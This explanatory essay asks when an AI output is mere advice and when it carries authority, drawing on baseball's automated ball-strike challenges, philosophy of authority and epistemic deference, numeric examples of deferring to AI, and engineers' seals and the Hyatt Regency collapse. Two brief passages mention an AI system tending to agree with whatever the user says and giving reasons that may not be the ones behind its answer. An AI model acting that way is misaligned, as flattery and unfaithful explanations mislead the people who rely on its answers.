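# When an AI Output Carries Authority and When It Only Advises

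## What separates advice from authority?

Advice is an output that the recipient may weigh, follow or ignore without having to justify the choice to anyone. Authority is the standing that a person, office or output has when others ought to believe or follow it without deciding the matter again for themselves. A court's judgment in a dispute has authority, while a friend's opinion about the same dispute is only advice, even if the friend is a better lawyer than the judge.

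Philosophers usually distinguish practical authority over what people do, such as a judge's or an umpire's, from epistemic authority over what people have reason to believe, such as a reliable expert's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), which calls the epistemic kind "theoretical", contrasts a doctor's diagnosis, which is a reason to believe something, with a practical authority's directive, which is a reason to do something. AI systems now produce diagnoses, risk scores and instructions in the same confident prose, and the wording seldom shows whether the reader is free to disregard the output.

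### One pitch, three calls

In baseball, when a pitcher throws the ball and the batter does not swing, the home-plate umpire judges whether it passed through the strike zone, a region above home plate. If it did, the pitch is a "strike" and counts against the batter. If not, it is a "ball" and counts in the batter's favour. A spectator behind the plate can shout "strike" without affecting the game, but when the umpire says the same word, the count changes. Under the official rule on appeals, in Baseball Rules Academy's *8.02 Appeal of Umpire Decisions*, the umpire's judgment on balls and strikes "is final", and a manager who persists in coming out to argue about it faces ejection.

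Since the 2026 season, a machine has also been able to call pitches. MLB (2025), the North American major league, announced an Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge System in which twelve cameras track every pitch and the system compares each pitch with a rectangle scaled to the batter's height. The measurement has no effect on the game unless the batter, pitcher or catcher disputes the umpire's call by tapping a cap or helmet. The scoreboard then shows where the ball went, and that result confirms or overturns the call.

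The league's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), explains whose call stands and when. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right. A player has about two seconds to challenge, and the umpire can refuse a challenge that is late or prompted by the dugout. Nobody can challenge while a fielder is standing in as pitcher. If the cameras fail to track the pitch, the umpire's call stands. The guide also notes that the rulebook describes the strike zone as a three-dimensional box, while the system tests a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate because the box version produced inconsistent strike calls in trials.

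During the spring training trial of 2025, players challenged 2.6 percent of called pitches and won 52.2 percent of those challenges. The other 97.4 percent stood as the umpire called them, presumably including some that the cameras would have reversed. The league also delays the release of pitch-location data so that nobody can pass it to a player in time for a challenge. A viewer who sees the data a few seconds later may know better than the umpire whether the pitch was a strike, but has no say in the call, because the rules of the game determine who has the final word regardless of who is right.

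### Command, counsel and the final word

Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that "Do this" can come from a commander or an adviser, and that careless readers mistake one for the other. He thought telling them apart required looking at who is speaking, to whom, and on what occasion. He defined the two by the reasons behind them. A command is an instruction given "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it". Counsel is an instruction that the speaker justifies by its benefit to the hearer.

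Hobbes concludes that a command can oblige the hearer, for example when the hearer has promised to obey, but counsel cannot, because the harm of ignoring it falls on the person who ignores it. Promising to follow someone's counsel turns it into a command. Whoever asks for counsel has no right to punish the counsellor for it, since asking gives the counsellor permission to say what seems best. Hobbes also saw that tone misleads, because an order remains an order even when a general phrases it as gentle advice to make hard work easier to bear.

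Hobbes's claim that a command always aims at the commander's own benefit is hard to reconcile with the case of an umpire, who gains nothing from calling a strike. His test of reasons still holds, because an adviser relies entirely on reasons and an umpire need not give any.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart started from Hobbes's definition of command and introduced the term "content-independent" for the reasons that authoritative directives give. Such a directive gives people a reason to act because of where it comes from, and would have given them a reason even if its content had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as common ground among most theorists. For example, drivers have a duty to obey a speed limit of 55 miles per hour because of who set it, and they would have had the same duty if the limit were 50. The value of a tip to take the coast road, by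 contrast, depends on the facts about the road and on the adviser's record.

Content-independence raises the worry that an authority might make things true just by announcing them. Hart responded in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with the example of a game whose players first keep score themselves, then appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. The scoring rule stays the same and the scorer has a duty to apply it, so a player can truthfully say that a ruling was wrong even though it counts. Hart contrasted this with "scorer's discretion", a game in which the score is whatever the scorer chooses to announce, so no ruling can be mistaken. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that Hart accepted that judges exercise some discretion but denied that this turns adjudication into a game of scorer's discretion.

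A ruling can be final and still be wrong. Umpire Scorecards, an independent site, grades baseball umpires on accuracy, which would be pointless if a strike were whatever the umpire said. According to its *Automated Balls and Strikes*, the site used to penalise only near-certain errors but now grades umpires against the exact ABS rectangle, and the ABS challenge system appears to allow no margin of error. But any camera system has some measurement error, and a pitch that clips only the front edge of the rulebook's three-dimensional zone can still register as a ball on the flat rectangle. Baseball's official scorer, who decides such things as whether a batter earned a hit or benefited from a fielder's error, makes a preliminary call on the spot and has 24 hours after the game to revise it before it becomes final, according to Baseball Rules Academy's *9.01 Official Scorer (General Rules)*.

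### When obeying makes sense

Hobbes and Hart describe what an authority claims but leave open why a thinking adult should accept the claim. Robert Paul Wolff argued in 1970 that nobody should, because each person has a duty to act on their own moral assessment, and anyone who complies with an order for some reason other than its merits breaks that duty. Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, described the issue as whether "subjecting one's will to that of another" can be justified. His solution, the service conception, is that authority is justified by the service it does for the people under it. It consists of three theses, and a lifeguard who orders swimmers out of the sea illustrates all of them.

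The dependence thesis holds that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The lifeguard's order should reflect the swimmers' own good reason to avoid a dangerous current, not the lifeguard's wish to go home early.

The normal justification thesis sets out when an order deserves obedience. A person normally has authority over others if those others would comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following that person's directives than by weighing the reasons themselves. Swimmers who leave the water when a lifeguard tells them to will probably be safer than swimmers who each study the waves. The justification is piecemeal, so it may hold for tourists but fail for a local surfer who knows the beach better than the lifeguard does.

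According to the preemption thesis, a directive is "not to be added to all other relevant reasons" but should replace some of them (Raz, quoted in Himma, 2024, *The Nature of Authority*). The lifeguard has already taken the current into account, so a swimmer who weighs the order against their own reading of the current counts it twice. Suppose the lifeguard judges the water correctly on nine days in ten and the swimmer on seven. A swimmer who obeys only when the two agree, and otherwise follows their own judgment, will be right on seven days in ten, the same as with no lifeguard, so all the benefit comes from obeying when they disagree.

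Preemption has limits. A lifeguard's order to stay out of the water replaces the swimmer's own judgment of the waves, but it need not override the reason to swim out to a drowning child. Critics have asked how anyone can recognize such exceptions without repeating the deliberation that the order was meant to make unnecessary. Raz replied that people should depart from a directive only when it is clearly mistaken, which does not require fresh deliberation every time. This works when a lifeguard orders swimmers out of a flat calm sea, because the mistake is obvious, but it works less well for a source whose errors look just like its successes.

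Stephen Darwall raises a more serious objection. The normal justification thesis seems to give a financial adviser authority over a client who would earn more by following every instruction than by thinking about investments. Yet the adviser has no standing to demand compliance, and a client who ignores the instructions has not wronged the adviser. Raz replied that the client is free not to pursue the money, so the instructions are really conditional recommendations. He also argued that some choices, such as a present for a parent, are more important to make for oneself than to get right, and that a duty to follow a directive need not give the authority a matching right to demand obedience. Nathan Adams, another philosopher, would instead add to the theory a requirement that an authority be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with directing other people.

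Darwall's example matters for AI because software that outperforms its users is becoming common. If better performance were enough for practical authority, every sufficiently accurate forecast would be an order. According to Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Raz's theory also holds that people are justified in following a directive only if they can form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate. Placani treats this condition as a weakness of the theory. It is also a practical obstacle for users who cannot see a system's track record on cases like their own.

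### Office, expertise and control

Darwall's example calls for a distinction that the political theorist Richard B. Friedman drew in a 1973 essay, between being "in authority" and being "an authority". A person in authority holds an office, and others comply because they accept the procedure that filled it, even if they think the decision was wrong. Friedman saw the point of such offices as allowing people who cannot agree on what to do to agree on who will decide. A person who is an authority has special knowledge, and others defer by believing what that person tells them. The financial adviser is an authority on investments but is not in authority over the client. A retired umpire in the stands may be an authority on the strike zone, but shouting "strike" from there does not count as a call.

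Himma argues that epistemic authority and practical authority do not depend on each other. An oncologist with real expertise keeps epistemic authority no matter how many patients ignore the recommended treatment. A sergeant can order a soldier to march without knowing more about marching than the soldier does, but would have no practical authority if no one ever obeyed such orders. Himma's example of the boundary between advice and authority is a school guidance counsellor who tells a student "you simply must apply to university". The sentence has the form of a command, but the counsellor has no power to require anything.

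A machine can fairly easily count as something like an authority in the sense that an expert is one, and whether a person should believe it on that basis depends on its reliability. It is harder for a machine to be in authority. Leiter Reports (2010), a philosophy blog, summarises Raz as requiring that an authoritative directive express someone's view about what ought to be done. Himma holds that only personal beings can issue authoritative instructions. A set of cameras has no such view and is not a personal being, yet its result settles whether the batter is out.

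These fit together best if the output's authority comes from the rule that gives it effect. A committee of six club owners, four players and one umpire voted to let the measurement decide challenged pitches, and the measurement is binding because the committee had the power to make that rule. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, similarly argue that machine outputs in workplaces can acquire authority through an organisation's rules, without the machine holding authority as a human role-holder does. They also argue that responsibility stays with the people who set up and run the arrangement.

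Formal authority is the recognised right to make or approve a decision, while real authority is effective control over what is decided. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built a well-known model of how one party can hold formal authority while another holds real authority. For example, a head of department who signs every hiring list unread has formal authority over hiring, but whoever or whatever compiles the list has real authority. Yasseri and colleagues give an example in which an AI system recommends how to share out work. In one office, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the same recommendations become default assignments, and staff have to justify overriding them. The software is the same in both offices, but it has much more influence in the second, even though a manager may still sign off on the assignments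 there.

### Four questions to put to an output

A working test for telling advice from authority in a particular case has four questions. Must someone act on the output? Who must justify departing from it? Who may rely on it without checking? Who is accountable if it is wrong? The answers can differ from one recipient to another. The test can show that an output has authority in practice, but not whether that authority is legitimate.

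A doctor might suggest a blood pressure tablet to a friend over dinner, or sign a prescription for it. A chatbot might recommend the same tablet in reply to a question. The drug and the dose can be the same in all three cases.

| | Doctor's friendly remark | Signed prescription | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone act on it? | No | The patient need not; a pharmacist will ordinarily dispense it or have a reason to refuse | No |
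| Who must justify departing from it? | Nobody | A pharmacist who wants to change the drug or dose | Nobody |
| Who may rely on it without checking? | Nobody, though the friend has some reason to believe it | The pharmacist, on the choice of treatment but not on safety or authenticity | Nobody, on the strength of the answer alone |
| Who answers if it is wrong? | Usually nobody, unless the doctor was in effect treating the friend | The prescriber for the choice, the pharmacist for the dispensing | Mostly the person who acted on it; the provider's liability is less settled |

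The prescription is a mixed case. For the patient it is still close to advice, since an adult can choose not to fill it and doesn't have to explain why to the pharmacist. It has limited authority for the pharmacist, who checks for a dangerous dose or a clash with another medicine but does not repeat the diagnosis. The doctor had the same expertise at dinner, but the signature makes a named person responsible for the choice and allows a second professional to act on it.

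The chatbot's column describes an answer on somebody's phone. A clinic could connect the same model to its ordering software and keep the wording of the recommendation, but make the recommended tablet the default order and require a clinician who wants something else to type in a reason. A busy clinician might well stop checking the recommendation.

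## When should a person defer to an AI instead of weighing its answer?

Raz argued that swimmers should obey the lifeguard because those who second-guess a better judge of the sea end up less safe. In 2012 the philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied the same reasoning to belief. Under her preemption condition, which Popowicz quotes in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, the fact that an authority believes a claim p is a reason to believe p that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". A patient whose dermatologist says that a mole is harmless should believe it because the dermatologist does, and should stop counting their own impressions of the mole as evidence either way.

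A person who lets an authority's judgment replace their own reasons can still be aware of those reasons. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, illustrates this with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority still knows that they are in a hurry and what a ticket would cost, but neither fact affects their decision to stop.

### The track-record argument

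The main argument for preemption is the comparison of error rates that favoured obeying the lifeguard. Raz extended it to compromises, in which you give a more reliable expert's view extra weight but sometimes follow your own reasons instead. When you overrule the expert, your error rate stays as high as it was before. Popowicz applies the argument to degrees of confidence. If an authority is 78 percent confident in a claim, combining that figure with your own reasons for doubt gives you a lower figure that is probably less accurate.

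Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75 percent of the time and a red light the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right on 75 percent of trials. People tend to guess green about as often as it flashes, which makes them right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Zagzebski concludes that anyone who has identified an expert should always follow the expert's advice.

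Raz limited the argument to cases where there is "no other relevant information available", a condition Lackey quotes in full. The rats meet it because all they know about the next flash is the overall frequency. But people who consult an AI often have other information about the case.

### A disagreement in numbers

Take a yes/no question on which an AI is right 95 percent of the time and a person 80 percent. Suppose their errors are independent, so that a question the person gets wrong is no more likely than any other to mislead the AI. The AI is right and the person wrong with probability 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. The person is right and the AI wrong with probability 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. When the two disagree, the probability that the AI is right is therefore

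0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04) ≈ 0.83.

Over 1,000 such questions, the person and the AI will disagree about 230 times, and the AI will be right in 190 of those cases. Someone who always adopts the AI's answer gets 950 questions right, while someone who keeps their own answer in a random half of the disagreements gets 875. Raz's version of the argument, if anything, overstates how reliable the person's own judgment is in a disagreement, because someone who is right 80 percent of the time overall is right only 17 percent of the time when contradicting the AI.

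The person's opinion is still useful evidence. If the two agree, confidence in the AI's answer should rise from 95 percent to 0.76/0.77, or about 98.7 percent. If they disagree, it should fall to 83 percent, though the AI's answer is still the one to pick. A doctor might sensibly order a further test at 83 percent and skip it at 98.7, but strict preemption would leave the doctor at 95 percent in both cases. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, makes the general point that preemption often conflicts with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of new evidence.

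Suppose the person has a fact that the AI lacks. An AI labels a shadow on a lung scan as a tumour, but the doctor thinks it is harmless. With the accuracy figures above, the odds are 4.75 to 1 that the AI is right. The doctor then finds an old letter showing that the patient once had surgery at that spot. If such a history is ten times as common among patients with harmless shadows as among patients with tumours, the odds become 4.75 to 10, and the probability that the AI is right drops to 32 percent. If it is only twice as common, the probability is 70 percent. If the doctor already knew about the surgery when reading the scan, the doctor's opinion already reflects it, and the letter should not be counted again. The calculation gives only the probability of a tumour, and a 32 percent chance may still justify a biopsy.

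An AI with good average accuracy can also do poorly on some kinds of cases. If it is right on only 60 percent of scans from an older machine while the doctor is still right on 80 percent, the doctor will be right in 73 percent of their disagreements about those scans.

Correlated errors change the result less than one might expect. The AI gets 150 more questions right in every 1,000 than the person does, so the disagreements in which the AI is right outnumber those in which the person is right by 150, however much their errors overlap. The overlap does change how strongly the person's agreement supports the AI's answer.

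| How the errors overlap | Disagreements per 1,000 | AI right when they disagree | Shared answer right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same question | 250 | 80% | 100% |
| Independently | 230 | 83% | 98.7% |
| The person makes every error that the AI makes | 150 | 100% | 94.1% |

In the bottom row, the person never catches the AI's mistakes, so having them check its answer adds no safety. Real cases may come close to this when a model has learned from labels provided by people with the same training as its users, because the model can learn the labelers' mistakes along with their skill.

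### Replacing reasons or outweighing them

Lackey accepts that people should usually believe experts but denies that this requires preemption, in which the expert's word replaces the listener's own reasons. An expert who acts as an authority preempts in this way, while one who acts as an advisor gives the listener evidence to weigh with everything else. Expert witnesses at a trial are advisors, since jurors would have little to do if the witnesses were authorities. Lackey thinks experts should always count as advisors where belief is concerned, however reliable they are.

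Lackey objects that the track-record argument does not distinguish replacing one's own reasons with the AI's answer from letting that answer outweigh them. A person who treats the AI's answer as strong enough to outweigh their own reasons every time also gets 950 questions right. Lackey also objects that some policies do better than constant deference, such as following the authority except when one is certain it is wrong.

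Whether that policy does better depends on how well people judge their own certainty. Suppose a person feels sure of the answer to 200 of the 1,000 questions, and the AI is right on 190 of those. If the person is right on 198, using their own answers instead of the AI's gains eight correct answers. If the person is right on only 180, it loses ten. The policy does better in this example only if the person is right more than 95 percent of the time when they feel certain, and few users of an AI have measured how often they are.

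Lackey's other complaint is that preemption leaves people defenceless against absurd advice. Zagzebski's own example is a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski replies that a patient may stop regarding such a physician as an authority. But a patient can recognise the absurdity only by comparing the prescription with what they already know about pills, and Lackey points out that this is just weighing. Preemption also leaves people who have set their own evidence aside for years with little to rely on if they later lose faith in the authority.

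The most careful defence of preemption comes from Constantin and Grundmann, in a paper also called *Epistemic Authority*. Their argument relies on undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to stop trusting a piece of evidence but not reasons to believe the opposite. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, gives the example of Fred, who sees red widgets and then learns that a red lamp is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but Fred can no longer tell by looking. Constantin and Grundmann argue that learning an authority's opinion has a similar effect, because it gives a layperson reason to think that someone better at evaluating the layperson's evidence has already done so. They call this source-sensitive defeat because it discredits one source of belief, here the layperson's own reading of the evidence.

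This version can handle the case of the 4,000 pills. Grundmann holds that expert testimony displaces only reasons that belong to the expert's field, so a layperson can still notice that other experts disagree or that the claim contradicts itself. He also warns against treating shock as a sign of error. For example, a student in a first logic course may find an argument obviously invalid, but if a hurried instructor says it is valid, the student may do well to believe the instructor.

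The defence depends on the assumption that the authority has seen the layperson's evidence. That assumption holds when a doctor and an AI look at the same scan, but fails once the doctor finds the letter about the surgery, which the AI hasn't seen. Popowicz draws a similar contrast between asking a physicist about subatomic particles, where a layperson's observations are almost certainly irrelevant, and consulting a doctor about symptoms that only the patient can feel.

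Constantin and Grundmann also consider a layperson who can check the expert directly. An astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but someone who goes outside on a clear night sees nothing. They say the question has left the astronomer's area of expertise, so preemption no longer applies. Jäger finds this odd because, by the same logic, seeing the comet would also remove the astronomer's authority, even though it would confirm the prediction. The case is simpler on the weighing view. If a chatbot says a program works and it crashes, the crash is better evidence than the chatbot's answer.

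Katherine Dormandy's objection to preemption, as Jäger reports it, concerns cases where a person and an authority agree. Someone who already had a good reason for a belief, and then learns that an authority shares the belief, has two reasons for it. Preemption requires that person to stop relying on the first. Dormandy thinks a belief should rest on all the good reasons for it, a view known as proper basing. Reasons against the authority's view also remain under consideration, but they lose their force because the authority has presumably already allowed for them. Preemptionists answer that keeping one's own reason counts it twice if the authority used it too.

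The table above shows when each side is right. When errors are independent, agreement raises confidence from 95 to 98.7 percent, as Dormandy would expect. In the bottom row, agreement doesn't raise confidence, as the double-counting objection implies. So how a user and a system came to agree matters, because a user who read the output first has not given an independent opinion.

Jäger's main objection is that preemption leaves no room for understanding. Teachers usually want pupils to see which of their reasons were good and where they went wrong, not to throw out those reasons and memorise the right answer. Jäger calls a person who helps others in this way a Socratic authority, and notes that such a person, like Socrates, may not know the answer. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely on a colleague's word, without having seen the test results.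 She knows the diagnosis is correct but cannot answer the patient's first question about it. A doctor who passes on an AI's diagnosis without having looked at the scan is in the same position. Understanding matters less for someone who only needs to know which bus to catch.

### Artificial epistemic authorities

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this debate to AI, using Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority. Under that definition, a source is an authority for a person who correctly believes that its substantially better epistemic position on a subject makes it able and prepared to help them reach the truth. Jäger says that a source that is right 80 percent of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78 percent of the time. Some philosophers add that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons. Lange drops this requirement,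 arguing that some AI systems clearly already function as authorities, and calls them artificial epistemic authorities.

AI preemptionism is the view that when an AI system is an authority, its output should replace the user's own reasons. Lange grants that this view is appealing because a narrow system can be very accurate and does not get tired. But he argues that three familiar objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is a machine.

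The first is that authorities do not know everything, so a layperson may have a good reason that the authority has missed. An AI's general success encourages users to assume that it has already considered their reasons, and its opacity makes this hard to check. The surgery letter would be easy to overlook for this reason.

The second objection is that preemption can trap people inside a corrupt community whose authorities they have learned to trust. Jäger thinks a strict definition weakens this objection for human authorities, because a racist preacher is not better placed to know the truth and so does not qualify. Lange worries that a bad AI authority would be harder to detect. People can sometimes spot a bad human authority by its inconsistencies, but an AI shows no hesitation or self-doubt and may also shape what its users read. That description fits an image classifier better than a chatbot,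 which can express doubt and list reasons on request. But those reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer, so they are a weaker check than they appear.

The third is that preemption cuts people off from their own grounds for belief. A patient who gives up a home-made theory for a doctor's explanation at least gets the explanation, but a doctor who drops a diagnosis for an unexplained output ends up dependent on the system without understanding the case.

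Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, on which an AI's output joins the user's reasons instead of replacing them. In practice it is a rule with exceptions. The user defers to the system by default but holds back or reconsiders in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
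- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to preemption than its name suggests. A user defers unless one of the exceptions applies, and disagreement counts as an exception only if the other party is about as reliable as the system. The calculation supports both the default and the exceptions, since the older scanner is an example of the first exception and the surgery letter is an example of the fourth. Grundmann could also accept much of the list, because he allows laypeople to use evidence about an expert's reliability.

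The fourth exception is the hardest to apply because users often cannot tell what a system considered. Lange suggests giving the system the missing reason and asking for a new assessment. The doctor could add the surgery to the patient's record and run the analysis again. This works well if the system weighs the new fact on its merits, but not if it tends to agree with whatever the user says.

Lange claims three advantages for the view. It keeps experts in practice, because they have to look out for exceptions. It gives a reason for human oversight based on accuracy, in addition to the usual moral ones. It also explains why distrust of an unproven system can be rational. The first claim is the weakest, because requiring experts to stay alert does not make them do so, and they have few errors to practise on when a system is right 95 percent of the time.

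The standard for deferring to an AI requires sustained accuracy in a domain, continuing reliability checks, and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Lange judges that few current systems meet this standard, although some narrow medical imaging tools come close after rigorous clinical validation. Greater capability alone is not enough, because someone still has to test the model on the kind of question at hand.

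### Expert or instrument?

Other philosophers deny that high accuracy makes an AI system an expert. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that expertise requires intellectual abilities and a relation to understanding that AI systems lack. In their view, however, a person who uses a system skilfully can form with it a "hybrid" agent that is both an expert and an authority, and people should ask whether to trust this pair. The University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, in its notice *New Publication*, summarises the paper as allowing AI only a weak authority in certain contexts.

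A tool can be more accurate than a person without understanding its subject. Someone with a fever should trust a thermometer over the back of their own hand. The argument of Ferrario and colleagues is about whom or what a patient should trust. If the expert is the radiologist working with the system, the patient should look at how accurate the two are together, because they may do better or worse than the system does alone in a laboratory test.

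In a 2026 article, Éloïse Boisseau disputes the popular argument that patients may trust an opaque AI in the same way they trust a specialist whose reasoning they cannot follow. According to the article's abstract on PhilPeople, Boisseau denies that a shared degree of opacity makes both of them "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. In the abstract for a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, Boisseau also objects to describing such systems as "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses".

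Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. They add that AI is a new kind of case, in which being a scientific instrument does not necessarily rule out being an expert.

Boisseau is right that a specialist's reasoning may be obscure to the patient, but other specialists can usually follow it and object to it. Lange similarly observes that human experts share a framework that lets others reconstruct their reasoning at least in part. Many AI systems are opaque to everyone, including the people who built them. Still, Majszak and Sartori are right that a source can deserve belief without being an expert.

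People check a source differently depending on whether they treat it as an instrument or an expert. They test an instrument against known samples and recalibrate it when it drifts. They ask an expert for credentials and reasons, and hold the expert responsible for bad advice. A chatbot will give reasons when asked, but nobody can discipline it for giving bad ones. Koskinen argues that the kind of trust that holds science together is possible only between agents who can take responsibility for what they do, so scientists can rely on AI applications but cannot trust them. On that view, scientists have to check AI applications mainly with the tests appropriate to instruments, and should not accept a fluent explanation as a substitute.

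### Believing an answer and letting it decide

Even if an AI has passed every test that Lange would set, and a doctor ought to believe its report on a scan, it does not follow that the AI has any right to decide on the treatment.

A decision depends on more than the facts. Popowicz describes a patient choosing between a shorter life of higher quality and the longest possible life regardless of its quality. An AI might predict survival under each treatment with 95 percent accuracy, and the patient might accept every prediction and still choose the treatment with the shorter survival because they value quality of life more.

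Jäger cites Benjamin McMyler's observation that people can obey a practical authority without trusting it to command the right action, but cannot believe an epistemic authority without trusting that what it says is true. A batter has to accept a called third strike even when sure that the umpire was wrong, but confidence in a chatbot's answer, however strong, creates no such obligation.

People may have a duty to believe reliable sources. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (Jarczewski, 2025) examines this question and the danger that bad authorities would abuse such a duty. But someone who neglects the duty has mainly reasoned badly and, like the client in Darwall's example, has not disobeyed anyone.

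Superior knowledge is often a good reason for giving someone the right to decide. Jäger gives the example of the head of a local fire department, who holds executive authority because she knows more about fires and rescues. Her firefighters have to follow her orders, however, because somebody appointed her. A hospital could similarly adopt a rule that an AI's reading determines which patients get a follow-up scan, and 95 percent accuracy would be a strong argument for doing so. Until it adopts that rule, a doctor who overrides the reading on a hunch is probably making a mistake, but is still entitled to make the decision.

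## What does a professional seal or certificate add to a document?

A hospital can give a scan reading authority by adopting a rule, while engineering documents get their authority from individual people. The state licenses engineers, and for most sizeable structures one of them must seal the design before anyone builds from it. The seal is a registered mark by which the engineer takes responsibility for the document. An identical drawing without the seal would be just as sound.

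### From draft to sealed drawing

In Missouri, an engineer's seal has the same legal effect as a signature. The state's seal statute, which the legal publisher FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2025, requires a seal on "final technical submissions", such as drawings, specifications and reports. The engineer must have prepared these or personally supervised their preparation, and is personally responsible for what they contain. The statute does not require a seal on "preliminary or incomplete documents", so an engineer trying out roof spans for a warehouse can send the client an unsealed preliminary layout.

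Under Utah's statute, available from Counsel Stack, whether a document is final depends on who receives it. An engineer who seals someone else's work must correct it before it goes to a building official for a permit or to a client as a finished design. A design counts as finished if the engineer presents it to the client as finished or could reasonably expect the client to see it that way. Marking it "draft" may therefore not help an engineer who knows that the client is about to build.

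Drafts are also under professional control. The Construction Specifications Institute (CSI, 2024) notes that state laws typically require a seal only on certain documents but require a licensed professional to be in charge of design work at every stage.

Once the drawing is sealed, several people act on it. The permit office checks it against the building code and decides whether construction may start. The builder orders materials from it, and a steel fabricator uses it to make shop drawings, which show how to cut and join each piece. The owner pays for the building and lets people in. None of them normally repeats all the engineer's calculations, and most owners could not.

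According to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US membership body, an engineer's seal "attests to the professional licensure" of whoever was in responsible charge of the work. NSPE (2018) does not describe it as a guarantee that the design is correct. The society also wants the law to allow only engineers to change a sealed document, and to require the engineer who makes the changes to note them and seal the document again. Otherwise the first engineer's name would stay on a design that he or she had never seen.

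### Who was in charge of the work?

Before sealing a document, an engineer must have had responsible charge of the work, which means direct control and personal supervision of it. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* describes the engineer as "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". Engineering decisions must come from that engineer or from people under the engineer's direction. Reviewing a finished drawing without having taken part in its design is not enough, because the reviewer may not see what the designer assumed or which alternatives failed. NSPE considers it unethical to seal drawings without proper involvement, a practice its ethics board calls "plan-stamping".

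State rules describe the same idea in different ways. The State of Minnesota tells its licensees that, under its rule, the signer must be the person "whose professional skill and judgment are embodied in the document". Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* instead lists things the engineer does, such as choosing the method, setting quality controls, talking to clients and correcting errors. Tripp (2024) reports in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* that North Carolina engineers could be in responsible charge only of their own employees until May 2024.

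The law is sometimes more lenient than the society about late review. In *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects* (2008), an architect had drawn plans for a warehouse and refused to seal them until the builder paid an extra $17,000. The builder hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, who reviewed and modified the plans, added structural and storm-water calculations, and sealed every page. Nobody argued that the plans were substandard, but the licensing board ordered a three-year suspension because Bird had not supervised the architect. The Supreme Court of Missouri reversed the board's decision, holding that the statute as it then stood "only allocates personal responsibility" and did not require one licensed professional to supervise another.

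Utah lets an engineer thoroughly review and then seal work by another licensed engineer, an architect or a "person exempt from licensure". An AI system has no licence and is not a person in the ordinary legal sense, so none of these categories clearly covers its designs. Its closest counterpart is an unlicensed drafter, whose work the engineer has to supervise.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City fell onto a crowd, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The Missouri Court of Appeals described how the design went wrong and what the seal on it meant in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988).

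One walkway hung directly above the other. In the original design, six steel rods ran down from the roof, through the fourth-floor walkway and on to the second-floor walkway. The steel fabricator had trouble making this arrangement and proposed two sets of rods instead. The upper set would hold up the fourth-floor walkway, and the second-floor walkway would hang from the fourth-floor one on the lower set.

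Each walkway put a load P on each of its hanging points. In the original design, each fourth-floor connection carried only P, because the second-floor walkway's load went straight up the rod. In the new design, the same connection carried 2P. The upper rod carried 2P in both designs, so someone who considered only the rods could easily have missed the difference.

Federal investigators found that the original connections had only about 60 percent of the capacity that the city's building code required. Doubling the load should cut that to about 30 percent, and the investigators found 31 percent for the finished walkways. The National Bureau of Standards concluded that the walkways could barely hold their own weight from the day they were built, with almost no capacity to spare for people.

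Jack Gillum, the president of the engineering firm, put his seal on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, said he had expected the fabricator to design the connections. But the drawings looked as though the engineers had already designed them, and they left out load figures the fabricator would have needed. Each side thought the other had done the calculation.

The firm had several chances to catch the mistake. One of its technicians asked Duncan about the change from one rod to two, and Duncan replied that it was "basically the same". Duncan also assured an architect that the new arrangement was safe, though he had not done the necessary calculations. The firm then approved the fabricator's shop drawings without checking the connection. After part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction, the owner paid the firm to recheck all the steel in the lobby. The engineers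 checked only the roof steel but reported that they had found the walkways "to be satisfactory".

Missouri's licensing board had to file a complaint with a separate commission before it could revoke an engineer's licence. The commission heard evidence and decided whether there were grounds for discipline, which included incompetence, misconduct, gross negligence and dishonesty. If there were, the board chose the penalty, and the engineer could appeal to the courts. In the Hyatt case, the commission sat for 27 days and produced a 442-page decision. It defined gross negligence as "conscious indifference to a professional duty", which is more than carelessness. The board revoked the licences of Duncan and Gillum and the firm's certificate. The appeal court upheld all three revocations, but struck out one finding against Gillum because the complaint had not included it.

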